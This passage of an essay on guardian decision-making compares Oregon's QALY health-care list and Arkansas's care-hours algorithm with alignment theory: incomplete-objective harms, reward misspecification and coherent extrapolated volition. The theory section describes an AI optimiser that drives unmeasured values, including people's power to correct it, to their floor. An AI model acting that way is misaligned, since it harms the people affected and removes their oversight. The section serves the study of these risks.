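| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capping a tooth | $38.10 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.32 | $119 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | 34.1 | $118 |
| Removing an appendix | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | 46.6 | $123 |

An operation for ectopic pregnancy costs $4,015, as much as 105 tooth caps, and either use of the money produces about 34 QALYs. On this measure, a state that can pay for only one or the other has no reason to prefer saving the woman's life.

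DiPrete and Coffman report that the draft conflicted with the judgement of every commissioner, doctors and laypeople alike. In another of their examples, treatment for teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking outranked moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. The quality weights were meant to measure importance, and they rated an appendix operation twelve times as high as a tooth cap, even before counting the years the benefit would last. DiPrete and Coffman are therefore not quite right to conclude that such an analysis measures the cost of remedying a condition but cannot show how important it is to treat it at all. But the formula gave no priority to one very large benefit over many small ones.

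The commission never sent the draft to the legislature. Some experts blamed poor data, but Hadorn thought better data would not have helped, because people follow a "rule of rescue". They feel bound to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger, and a ranking by cost per QALY does not account for that duty.

Others wanted to keep the formula but ask the public a different question. A person may rate a condition halfway between death and health, which values a year with it at 0.5, yet prefer saving 25 lives to curing 100 people of it. That preference implies that a year with the condition is worth at least 0.75, so curing it earns at most half as many points.

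Baron and Ubel suspected that the people judging the list were also inconsistent. They asked 70 volunteers on the web to rate 16 treatments, taking the cost of each into account. Each volunteer then saw the treatments ranked by that volunteer's ratings and could say which were in the wrong place. The volunteers tended to move expensive, highly beneficial treatments up, as if they had stopped thinking about cost once they saw the whole list. The tendency was weak (an average correlation of 0.11 with cost), and 23 of the 70 wanted no changes.

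People also seem to overrate minor complaints when they use a rating scale. In an earlier study, Ubel and colleagues asked people to rate a pea-sized cyst on the hand that causes mild pain about once a month. The average answer was 92 out of 100. Taken literally, that makes curing 12 or 13 people as good as saving one life, other things being equal. If Oregonians made the same mistake in the telephone survey, the formula overvalued tooth caps.

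So the draft may have been bad, as the commissioners thought, but for a different reason. Even with perfect medical data, a guardian would find that people's ratings disagree with their rankings, and it would have to choose which to treat as the mistake.

### Moving lines by hand

The commission gave up the formula and started again with 17 categories of treatment. The top category covered sudden illnesses that are fatal if untreated but from which treated patients recover fully. Maternity care came second, then treatments that prevent death without full recovery, then preventive care for children. Treatments that make little or no difference to quality of life came last. The commission ranked the categories using what it had heard from the public, and ordered the treatments within each category by benefit and cost.

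Then the commissioners moved individual lines wherever they thought the result was wrong. The Oregon Health Services Commission's report to the legislature, *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991), defined basic care as "a floor beneath which no person should fall". The commission asked for money to fund all the categories it called essential and most of those it called very important.

Oregon needed federal permission, and on 3 August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the US health secretary, refused it. His department said the ranking would violate the new Americans with Disabilities Act because it was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than a non-disabled person's. Terdal's *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (2024), a letter to Oregon legislators, reproduces the refusal in full.

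One objection to the survey drew on studies finding that people without a disability rate life with it lower than people who have it do. The commission had noticed the same pattern in its own results. Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey's influence was real but limited. The department answered by citing Oregon's own analysis. When all the survey's values were replaced with 0.5, more than 120 services moved at least 30 places on the list, and one moved 161.

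The department also objected to the hand adjustments because the commissioners had used "ability to function" as a criterion. The state would have paid for liver transplants for cirrhosis unless alcohol had caused it, and the department saw no medical reason for that exception either.

Under the San Diego weights, a woman with paralysed legs who moves her own wheelchair scores 1 − 0.333 − 0.060 = 0.607. An operation that saves her life and leaves her in that condition for 40 years yields about 24 QALYs. The same operation on someone who then lives 40 years with no symptoms yields 40, so saving her counts for about 60% as much.

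A commission could avoid this by setting her weight at 1. But then a treatment that let her walk again would earn no points, because the formula would already count her as being in full health. If the commission asked wheelchair users to rate the condition instead of the general public, the gap would shrink, but so would the value of a cure. It could also count every year of life saved as 1 and use the lower weights only for treatments that improve health. Many people would find that fair, but the commission would have to give up using a single measure to decide everything.

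Oregon removed the survey. According to DiPrete and Coffman, federal lawyers would accept only two criteria, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs, though the refusal itself referred to a wide range of permissible factors. The list that took effect in February 1994 began as a computer sort on those two criteria. Commissioners then adjusted about 75% of the lines by hand, according to the Oregon Health Services Commission's *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List*. The refusal was meant to keep prejudice out of the ranking but made it depend more on the private judgement of the eleven commissioners.

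### What the list did

Legislators could decide how far down the list to pay, but not change its order. In the 1997 version, they funded the list through line 574 of just over 740. Health Economics Research's *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Reform Demonstration*, written for the federal government, found that the list had not controlled spending as well as some in the state had hoped, partly because each change needed approval. DiPrete and Coffman give the actuary's estimate that the funded lines cost about 90% as much as the whole list would. Much of the most expensive care ranked near the top, and the state always paid for diagnosis.

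The plan extended cover to far more people. More than 1.5 million had used it by 2007, in a state of 3 to 4 million, though people moved in and out over those years.

In 2006 the commission went back to a formula. It gives each condition up to 10 points for its effect on healthy years of life, and up to 5 each for its effects on suffering, other people and vulnerable groups. In some categories it also gives up to 5 points for preventing complications. It multiplies the total by the treatment's effectiveness, by the share of patients who will need it, and by a weight for the category. Maternity and newborn care has a weight of 100, managing chronic disease 75, comfort care 65, and treating a non-fatal condition 20.

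Suppose two treatments each have 12 points, an effectiveness score of 4 and a need score of 1. If one manages a chronic disease, it scores 12 × 4 × 1 × 75 = 3,600. If the other treats a non-fatal condition, it scores 12 × 4 × 1 × 20 = 960. The whole difference comes from the weights that the commissioners chose. Anyone who thinks 75 is too high can at least see the number and dispute it.

The state still adjusts the results by hand, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013). The argument over disability also continues. More than thirty years after Sullivan's refusal, Terdal wrote his letter to thank a committee for supporting a bill to ban QALYs from the ranking.

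### Hours of help in Arkansas

Oregon ranked treatments, whereas Arkansas scored each person. Its ARChoices programme sends aides to help elderly and disabled people wash, dress and eat, so that they can live at home instead of in a nursing home. Before 2016, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help they needed. From 1 January 2016, a nurse still filled in an assessment, but an algorithm set the hours.

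The method, called Resource Utilization Groups, came from nursing homes, which used it to predict how much staff time different kinds of residents take up. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Arkansas's version sorted people into groups using about 60 of the assessment's answers, including those about fever, weight loss and ventilator use. Each group had a preset number of hours of care, so two people in the same group got the same number of hours even if one had needs that the 60 answers didn't cover.

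Ethel Jacobs was 90, bedridden, and had advanced dementia and a feeding tube. Her son looked after her when he wasn't at work. The new system cut her home care from 46 to 35 hours a week. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) reports that 47% of participants lost hours. People who sued in state court alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Both figures come from the plaintiffs' side. The 47% also doesn't show whether the formula gave too little care or the nurses had given too much, and some of the other 53% may have gained hours.

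The coding errors are easier to judge. Lecher reported that a contractor had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes. The software also mishandled cerebral palsy, so hundreds of people got the wrong number of hours of care, usually too few. These errors were discovered because lawyers made the state explain how the system worked. A participant who received only a letter with a new number of hours could not have found them.

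The courts dealt mostly with whether the state had properly explained and announced its changes. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the state to restore Jacobs's hours until it gave specific written reasons for the change, but his ruling covered only her. On 14 May 2018 state judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone in the programme. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, he did so because the department's public notice had not explained what was changing or how much it mattered. He did not rule that the formula gave people too little care. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reported that a week later he had to repeat the order and summon the department to explain why it was not in contempt.

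The system that replaced it was simpler and harsher for some people. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyers who had fought the first system, says that the new one classified 30% of participants as ineligible for any care. Many lost their hours before they could appeal. In 2022 a federal appeals court let three of them pursue claims against the officials responsible, and the next year the state agreed to pay $460,000 and change its procedures (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case*, 2023).

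### What formulas do better

Leaving the decision to nurses also had a drawback, because a participant's hours depended on which nurse came. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reported that a federal Medicaid official had told the state it could not let nurses use discretion in allocating hours. A formula gives two people with the same answers the same help, regardless of who visits or how tired the visitor is.

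Formulas also tend to be more accurate than experts when somebody can check the answer. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared expert judgement with mechanical rules in predicting things like illness and behaviour. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did substantially better in only a small minority of studies. This is strong evidence for letting a formula predict whether someone will fall or end up in hospital. It is much weaker evidence for letting a formula decide how many hours of care Jacobs should have, because no later event shows what the right number was.

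Discretion can hide prejudice as well as inconsistency. In the early 1960s, when Seattle had too few kidney machines, a committee of seven citizens chose who would live, and it considered candidates' income, marriages and churchgoing. Its members were conscientious people with a terrible task. If they had written down a formula that gave points for going to church, readers would have objected immediately.

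The best argument for formulas is that people can test and correct them. In Oregon, federal lawyers could show how much the telephone survey mattered because someone had replaced its values with 0.5 and run the ranking again. Nobody can test a nurse's intuition this way. When programmers correct the code for cerebral palsy, they correct it for everyone, whereas retraining one nurse helps only her patients. But these advantages depend on people being able to see the formula and get an answer when they challenge it, which Arkansas allowed only under court order.

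Unlike the formula, a nurse who walked into Jacobs's bedroom could use discretion to respond to something that wasn't on any form. The more a guardian relied on its formula, the more the formula's omissions would matter.

### The theorem on incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such an omission does harm. In their model, people's welfare U depends on L attributes of the world and rises with each. Limited resources rule out some combinations of attributes, and each attribute has a minimum value. People give a robot a proxy, an objective that rises with some of the attributes and omits the rest. The robot's only aim is to make the proxy as high as possible.

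They prove that if the world reaches a stable state, every attribute the robot ignores ends at its minimum, because the robot can keep converting whatever remains above that minimum into something that counts toward its goal.

That need not be a disaster, since the floor might be high enough for people to live well. The main theorem covers lower floors and assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level u, the set of possible states with welfare of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Under this assumption, for any incomplete proxy and any level of welfare, however low, the robot will eventually push people to that level or below it if the floor of some ignored attribute is low enough. Without the assumption, this guarantee of harm fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

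Diminishing returns usually satisfy the assumption. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's "sensitivity" as the welfare gained per unit of resources spent on it. The theorem applies if every sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, if the attributes contribute separately to both welfare and resource use, and if the resources needed to increase an attribute by one unit never fall close to zero.

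Suppose a guardian provides food, health and liberty. People's true welfare is

U = ln(food) + ln(health) + ln(liberty).

The three amounts can total at most 30, and none can fall below 0.1. People start with 3 units of each, so their welfare is 3 × ln 3, or about 3.30. The guardian scores only food and health.

The guardian first uses its 21 unused units to raise food and health to 13.5 each, leaving liberty unchanged, which brings welfare to 6.30. Its score can still rise, so it converts liberty into food and health until liberty reaches its floor and food and health reach 14.95 each. This adds about 0.20 to the score but lowers liberty's contribution to welfare by 3.40. Welfare ends at 2 × ln 14.95 + ln 0.1, or about 3.11, which is lower than at the start.

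| Outcome | Food | Health | Liberty | True welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.30 |
| Liberty left alone | 13.5 | 13.5 | 3 | 6.30 |
| Food and health maximised, floor of 0.1 | 14.95 | 14.95 | 0.1 | 3.11 |
| Food and health maximised, floor of 1 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 1 | 5.35 |
| Food and health maximised, floor of 0.01 | 14.995 | 14.995 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Equal split | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.91 |

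People end up worse off even though the guardian has spent more than three times as much on them. This result depends heavily on how low liberty can fall. If it could not fall below 1, people would be much better off than at the start, though still worse off than under an equal split. A constitutional minimum could therefore do a lot of good even if nobody knew how to score liberty.

The theorem is about an agent that never stops optimising, and neither state did that. Oregon's commissioners overruled their formula, and Arkansas's algorithm only sorted people into groups. The theorem therefore applies better to a powerful guardian than to a welfare office, but it doesn't cover a guardian that stops once people have enough food and health.

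*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses another way to get an objective wrong, which is to give an agent a small reward for reaching a stepping stone on the way to its real goal. Suppose the agent earns 100 points for reaching the goal but must then wait about 1,000 days for another chance. If it earns 5 points a day at the stepping stone, it does best to stay there for ever. A guardian rewarded even slightly for each day people spent in rehabilitation might never let them finish it.

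### Repairing the objective

One of the three remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to make the robot leave every ignored attribute as it found it. In the example, liberty stays at 3 and welfare reaches 6.30. People don't have to correct the guardian later, but it must recognise whatever they value and left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard when the list is long and partly unknown.

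Another remedy lets people intervene at regular intervals, either to change the robot's objective or to switch it off. Intervention alone isn't enough, because a badly behaved robot could destroy a great deal of liberty to gain a little food before anyone reacted. The safest policy against such a robot is to switch it off at once and gain nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot wastes nothing. People then set its objective to the attributes that would currently add most to their welfare, and replace them as conditions change. Each step makes people better off, as long as the robot moves slowly compared with how fast they respond and the leading attributes don't all matter equally.

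The third remedy combines the other two and can reach the best possible outcome. At each review, people tell the guardian to trade the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose they have 14.95 units each of food and health and 0.1 of liberty. They tell the guardian to balance food against liberty, which gives 7.525 of each and raises welfare from 3.11 to 6.74. Further reviews bring welfare closer to the maximum of 6.91.

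The second and third remedies depend on people being able to correct the guardian, and the paper warns that the robot must not hinder them. Oregon had a procedure for making corrections. The commission revised its list every two years and moved cochlear implants up when the evidence for them improved. In Arkansas, stopping the first algorithm took more than two years of lawsuits, and a superintelligence could change far more in that time than the algorithm did.

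The attribute the guardian ignores may be the one people need to correct the guardian. If liberty includes the power to change what the guardian counts, people could lose that power while their food and health are still improving, before most of them see any reason to use it.

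## Giving people what they would want if they knew more

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies rely on people to notice what a guardian's objective has left out. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) gives more of that job to the guardian. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, then act where those wishes agree.

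Yudkowsky's simplest case is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

### A village asks for a casino

Suppose a fishing village of 100 adults asks its guardian for a casino. To find the villagers' volition, the guardian would model each of them in detail and make four changes to the model.

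- **They know more.** Many villagers expect to win. A roulette wheel with a single zero keeps 1/37 of all stakes on average, so a man who bets 10 credits 160 times a night, on 100 nights a year, will probably lose about 4,300 credits. He may lose interest when he learns this, or he may think 43 credits a fair price for an evening out.
- **They think faster, and better.** After another week's thought, they may realise that they mostly wanted somewhere to go after dark, and that a dance hall would suit them more.
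- **They are more the people they wish they were.** Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants to kill a man he hates, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The guardian sides with the belief. It would treat a gambler who wishes he could stop in the same way.
- **They have grown up further together.** People's views change through living and arguing with others, so the guardian doesn't model each villager alone in a padded cell.

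The villagers might not want the casino if they knew more, but this is not guaranteed. Better information may also do little for someone who has learned from long poverty to ask for nothing.

Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how far to trust such a prediction. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when a man would complain whether or not he got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone opened it, so the distance is short, whereas a wish at a long distance would baffle him.

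A guardian might predict what humanity would want more accurately than what one village would want. Modelling people in enough detail could create conscious copies of them, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid even if doing so made the predictions less accurate. He thought the errors might matter less for the whole population, just as pollsters can forecast a national vote without knowing how any particular person will vote. In a village of 100 people, a few wrong predictions could change the result.

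### How the wishes combine

Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority to decide. He suggested that a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He gave no formula, but suppose the guardian multiplies the number of people on each side by the strength of their preference, then takes off a share for muddle. In a village of 100, 60 people want the casino with a strength of 1, and the guardian takes off half for muddle, which leaves 30 points. Ten people clearly oppose it with a strength of 4, which makes 40 points, and the other 30 don't care, so the village gets no casino. The result depends on the size of the discount, and the guardian can't find the right size by examining the villagers' minds. If it took off only a quarter, the supporters would have 45 points and win.

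He also wanted the AI to listen more carefully for "no" than for "yes", especially with distant wishes. Suppose people's unimaginably distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. This protects people from a guardian that would remake their lives for reasons they couldn't understand, but it also favours whatever already exists. For example, a distant objection might be enough to keep a casino from opening in one village but not enough to close an identical casino in the next.

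Yudkowsky would probably not have wanted CEV to rule on casinos. He meant it as an "initial dynamic", a procedure that runs first to determine what arrangement people want. They might choose a legislature, a constitution or no AI. If they chose to go on living under CEV, he hoped it would set a few background rules that people could learn and understand, and leave the details of their lives alone. He began to doubt the weighting rules while he was still writing, because an AI that must always compromise may find it too hard to replace the compromise with something better. But someone still has to decide on the village's request, and a guardian that used CEV to allocate resources would need weights of some kind.

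### Why not write down good values now

The builders of a guardian could skip the extrapolation and give it the best values they know. Yudkowsky's main objection is that people keep discovering that their values were bad. He noted how recently Black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and wondered which ordinary practices of 2004 would horrify later generations. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, asks what the Ancient Greeks should have done if they had been programming an AI. A conscientious Greek who wrote down his values might well have included slavery. According to the article, a reader who would give the AI "liberal democratic values" might want to adjust her definition after more discussion, and would not want to be stuck with the first draft a million years later.

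A written list of principles would also be incomplete. Yudkowsky thought human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so an AI that faithfully followed ten principles would ignore the rest. He used Williamson's humanoids as an example.

His other reason was fairness. He thought the programmers of a superintelligence deserved no larger vote than anyone else, and tested this by asking how he would advise al-Qaeda programmers who were competent, cautious and honestly afraid of making a mistake. Neither side would adopt the other's values, but he thought both could accept the advice to extrapolate what everyone would want, because each would expect wiser people to come round to its view. That might prevent a fight over what goes into the AI, though at least one side would be disappointed by the result.

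Even extrapolating everyone's wishes requires a value judgment about whom to include. Yudkowsky starts with all living humans, about six billion people at the time. Chimpanzees, digital minds and people not yet born get a say only if the living would want them to have one. He saw a real possibility that 80% of people would stay selfish even after extrapolation, and would let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He still would not write a bill of rights to prevent this, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

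As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He pointed out that even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. A judge from our own time would have the hard job of deciding whether an outcome that shocked her was a moral improvement or a disaster.

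### Advice from a later self

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who would need years of education before he could have any view on how to program an AI. The more a guardian improves Fred, the less the improved version resembles him. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognise any of the men he might become. If he would not, it is unclear why their wishes should decide what he gets.

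In a 2026 online discussion of AI 2040, a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, one participant said that people often refuse to identify with a version of themselves that has thought for a thousand years. The participant tentatively suggested that an AI should do what this later self would do if it were trying to help the present one, rather than adopt the later self's values. The AI would do this only where the answer was the same across different times and many simulated futures.

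The philosopher Michael Smith draws a similar distinction, using an example from Gary Watson. A squash player has just lost badly and is so angry that if he goes over to shake his opponent's hand, he will hit him with the racket. A calmer version of him would go over and shake hands, but the angry player shouldn't copy that version. The calmer version would advise him to leave the court instead. Similarly, the villagers' later selves might find all gambling dull, yet advise the guardian to give the present villagers a casino with low stakes and an early closing time.

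This makes the later self much less of a threat, but it leaves open what counts as helping. An adviser who cares about the villagers' pleasure may recommend the casino, while one who wants them to become more like herself may recommend a library. The guardian could tell the adviser to use the present villagers' own idea of help, but they might change that idea if they knew more.

### Different routes to different wishes

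What people would want may depend on the order in which they learn things. If the villagers met families ruined by gambling before studying the odds, they might see the casino as a trap. If they first spent a cheerful year running one, they might see the same odds as the price of cheap entertainment. *coherent extrapolated dreaming*, an essay on CEV, observes that the proposal doesn't specify exactly which experiences make people wiser, or how the results would govern the AI's actions.

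Yudkowsky proposed starting from people's present idea of wisdom. The guardian asks what definition of wisdom the villagers would choose if they knew more and thought faster, then lets those wiser villagers choose again, and keeps track of how far they have moved from the present villagers. This stops the guardian from starting with its own idea of wisdom. The order still matters, since each round begins where the last one ended.

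A participant in the discussion of *some biases and selection effects in ai risk discourse* accepts that the result may depend on the path, but argues that it only has to be good on average over the possible paths. Similarly, people don't think a school has failed because a different teacher would have produced slightly different adults. But to calculate an average, the guardian needs a measure of how good each result is, which the villagers' extrapolated wishes were supposed to provide.

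Reflection may also lead different people to different values. A reader of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* objects that there is no single set that everyone would reach. Yudkowsky was more hopeful. He thought many disagreements come from mistakes about facts, and that when people's wishes are combined, hatred tends to cancel out and goodwill adds up. For example, Catholics and Protestants in Belfast wished harm to each other, so their wishes conflicted, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well. The idea is attractive, but he offered no evidence that most people's wishes would be like Gandhi's.

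He did not think agreement was certain. He allowed the programmers to try a few reasonable definitions of what humanity "wants", but not to keep trying new ones until they found one they liked. If no agreement appeared, the AI should stop and leave the problem to people. That is a good rule for an AI that nobody depends on yet, but a guardian that already runs the village cannot stop so easily. If it leaves the casino's plot empty, for example, the opponents get what they wanted.

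### Acting on wishes nobody has voiced

If the guardian refuses the casino because the villagers would refuse it on reflection, the villagers may reasonably ask how this differs from paternalism. The guardian can answer that it is following their wishes, but the humanoids could have told Underhill the same thing.

Yudkowsky saw this danger between humans. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He made an exception for superintelligence. Suppose a genie explains to Fred that his wish will kill him, Fred angrily tells it to stop arguing, and the genie obeys. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between that and shooting Fred. The exception is convincing for a fatal wish that Fred cannot understand, but less so for a casino, which is neither fatal nor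 hard to understand.

Feinberg's soft paternalist would tell the villagers the odds and let them decide. A guardian following CEV predicts what they would decide if it told them. If its prediction is right, telling them leads to the same decision, and they also learn the reason for it. If they hear the odds and still want the casino, the guardian has good evidence that it predicted wrongly, at least about what they would want if they knew slightly more. For a decision like this one, a conversation and a trial year seem better than extrapolation. Extrapolation is more useful when asking is impossible, as with a baby, or when people could not recover from a first mistake.

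Yet Yudkowsky thought a CEV would hurt people if it argued with them or showed them its reasoning. They might stop working out their own philosophies and just ask the machine, until their extrapolated selves had no other method either. Krook similarly worries that when an AI decides for people, they lose the skill of deciding for themselves. But if the guardian doesn't show its reasoning, the villagers can't find its errors, just as people in Arkansas couldn't find errors from a letter.

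He expected the arrangement to be temporary. As people became wiser, their decisions would come closer to their volitions, until a direct vote gave the same result. The villagers would need a way to show they had reached that point, but a guardian that relied on its own predictions could always conclude that they hadn't.

### Private choices and unanimous wishes

A guardian could avoid much of this by working out separately what each person would want if they knew more, and giving each one a share of resources to use for it. Yudkowsky rejected this as a starting point because people with separate shares have no way to redesign the rules that separate them, whereas a collective procedure can decide to become an individual one. He also worried about infants, for much the same reason that Soares later gave.

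Even a collective procedure may try to protect some choices as private. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that protecting them can conflict with respecting wishes that everybody shares. His example has two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose his lascivious neighbour to it. The neighbour would enjoy reading it, but would get even more enjoyment from knowing that the prude had to.

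| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Neighbour reads it |
| Neighbour | Prude reads it | Neighbour reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose the guardian lets each man decide whether he reads the book. The prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so the guardian ranks nobody reading it above the prude reading it. It ranks the neighbour reading it higher still, because the neighbour would rather read it than have nobody read it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the neighbour reading it. The guardian's ranking is therefore circular, and whichever outcome it picks, another ranks higher. If it leaves the men alone, the neighbour reads the book, although both would have preferred the prude to read it.

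Sen proved the general result that no rule can always name a best option if it must work for every possible set of preferences, follow every unanimous preference, and let at least two people each decide one private matter. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights, so the prude could agree to read the book if his neighbour left it alone. Sen doubted that anybody could enforce such a contract without intruding on both men. A guardian could easily enforce it by monitoring what they read, but that would still be an intrusion.

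Sen himself suggested that a person might prefer something about his neighbour's life and still not want that preference to count. Under CEV, the guardian is similarly supposed to leave out any desire that the person would not want counted. If the prude withdraws his wish about the neighbour's reading, there is no longer a unanimous preference against leaving both men alone, and the circle disappears. But he may not withdraw it, since a devout man who knew more about the book might object to it even more.

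### What adding wishes assumes

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to tell a guardian how to combine people's wishes. Suppose each person ranks options consistently, including lotteries that give known chances of different outcomes, and the guardian does too. In technical terms, all of them satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose also that whenever everybody is indifferent between two options, the guardian is indifferent as well. Harsanyi showed that the guardian must then rank options by a weighted sum,

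W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ,

apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. Here U₁ is the first person's utility, a number that represents her preferences, and a₁ is the weight the guardian gives it.

The theorem doesn't require that one person's utility be comparable with another's, and it doesn't provide the weights. If the guardian divides all of Ben's utilities by five and multiplies his weight by five, W is unchanged. Suppose Ben's utility is 1 with the casino and 0 without it, and Ada's is the reverse. The guardian builds the casino if Ben's weight is larger and refuses if Ada's is larger. Both choices are consistent with the theorem. To get equal weights on a common scale, Harsanyi added the assumption that people can compare lives by imagining they have an equal chance of being anyone, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. He believed such comparisons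 rest on psychological laws that everyone shares. Even a guardian that knew those laws would be making a moral choice if it gave Ada and Ben equal weights.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the sum ignores fairness. Suppose Ada and Ben both want the only house available in a valley, each would gain 1 from it, and their weights are equal. W is 1 whether the guardian gives the house to Ada or to Ben. Tossing a coin also gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the guardian has no reason to toss one. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives both people a chance.

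Better information does help when people disagree about odds, a problem that Harsanyi's lotteries avoid because everybody knows their odds. A gambler and a casino owner may both favour the casino because each expects to take the other's money. The philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. If both learned the true odds, the guardian could tell whether they still agreed about the casino or had agreed only because one of them was mistaken.

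### Options that people cannot understand

The villagers understand what a casino is, but the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligence will have options that nobody has thought of and that human concepts don't describe well. He can't give a direct example, since any option he could describe would be one a human had thought of. So he imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve their interests, and writes fictional memoirs by humans who serve them under different instructions.

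| What the humans may do | What happens to the ants |
| --- | --- |
| Help with tasks that ants recognise, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | Disease destroys colonies, because the humans never studied it |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | The humans farm anteaters and release them beside colonies |
| Tell the ants things, but not act | Nobody can explain infection to an ant |
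| Use science, but act only in ways that ants recognise | The humans lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill as it is | The humans spread through the galaxy to guard ants that never leave Earth |

The last memoir comes closest to CEV. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has given up asking the ants what they want, and tries to establish what they would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop at high speed, so human engineers build the spaceships. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand relativity would no longer be much like an ant. The Council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but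 it would then be acting almost entirely on its own idea of what is good for ants.

People are better placed than the ants in some ways. They have language, and they can often judge a result without understanding how it comes about. A patient who knows no chemistry can accept a drug because she understands that it will save her life. People could still choose among a guardian's strangest options if they could describe the effects in terms of their own lives. Conitzer considers whether a superintelligence might not be so far beyond us, so that humans could follow most of its reasoning with effort and help. He sees no good reason to be confident of this, and mentions that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century.

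People could also tell the guardian to use only options that it can explain to them. Conitzer concedes that some of the limits in the memoirs may be acceptable, as long as everyone admits their drawbacks. The ants that kept their hill unchanged were safe, but the ants that allowed only familiar actions died of a fungus that the humans could have treated. People deciding how tightly to limit a guardian could not know in advance which group of ants they would resemble.

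Conitzer thinks it matters whether there are objective facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them, and people might feel more comfortable leaving it to fill in what their wishes don't cover. But he points out that it might turn out to be right to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with a society of lizards. People would then have to decide whether they had wanted the guardian to do what was right or to look after them.

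## Measuring welfare by what people are able to do

Coherent extrapolated volition and the simpler preference views all start from what people want, but people who have long gone without something often stop wanting it. In 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal, a survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Amartya Sen reports in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) that 48.5% of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, though widows in rural India were usually worse off. A guardian that allocated doctors based on these answers would have sent nearly all of them to the men.

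Philosophers call wants like these adaptive preferences. A widow can know exactly what a doctor could do for her and still feel that doctors are not for people like her.

Sen proposed judging how people are doing by their capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to do or be something, whether or not they take them. A man who fasts and a man who starves eat equally little, but only the man who fasts could choose to eat. The approach also differs from counting resources, because people need different amounts to do the same thing. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023), which formalizes the approach for AI systems, gives the example of a two-storey house that provides safe shelter to someone with strong legs but not to someone whose legs are failing.

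A guardian that adopted this approach would need to know which capabilities count. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten. Three concern the body: staying alive, being healthy and being safe from violence. The others are using one's mind and senses, having feelings for people and things, planning one's own life, belonging with others, living alongside animals and plants, playing, and having control over one's environment, including its politics. She holds that everyone is entitled to a minimum of each, and that extra health doesn't make up for having no say in politics. She treats the list as open to revision.

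Sen declined to write a list of capabilities. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he objected to theorists drawing up a single fixed list without public discussion, because what belongs on a list depends on its purpose and on the time. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on basic schooling and health rather than on whether everyone could communicate across the country. The internet later made nationwide communication a more reasonable goal.

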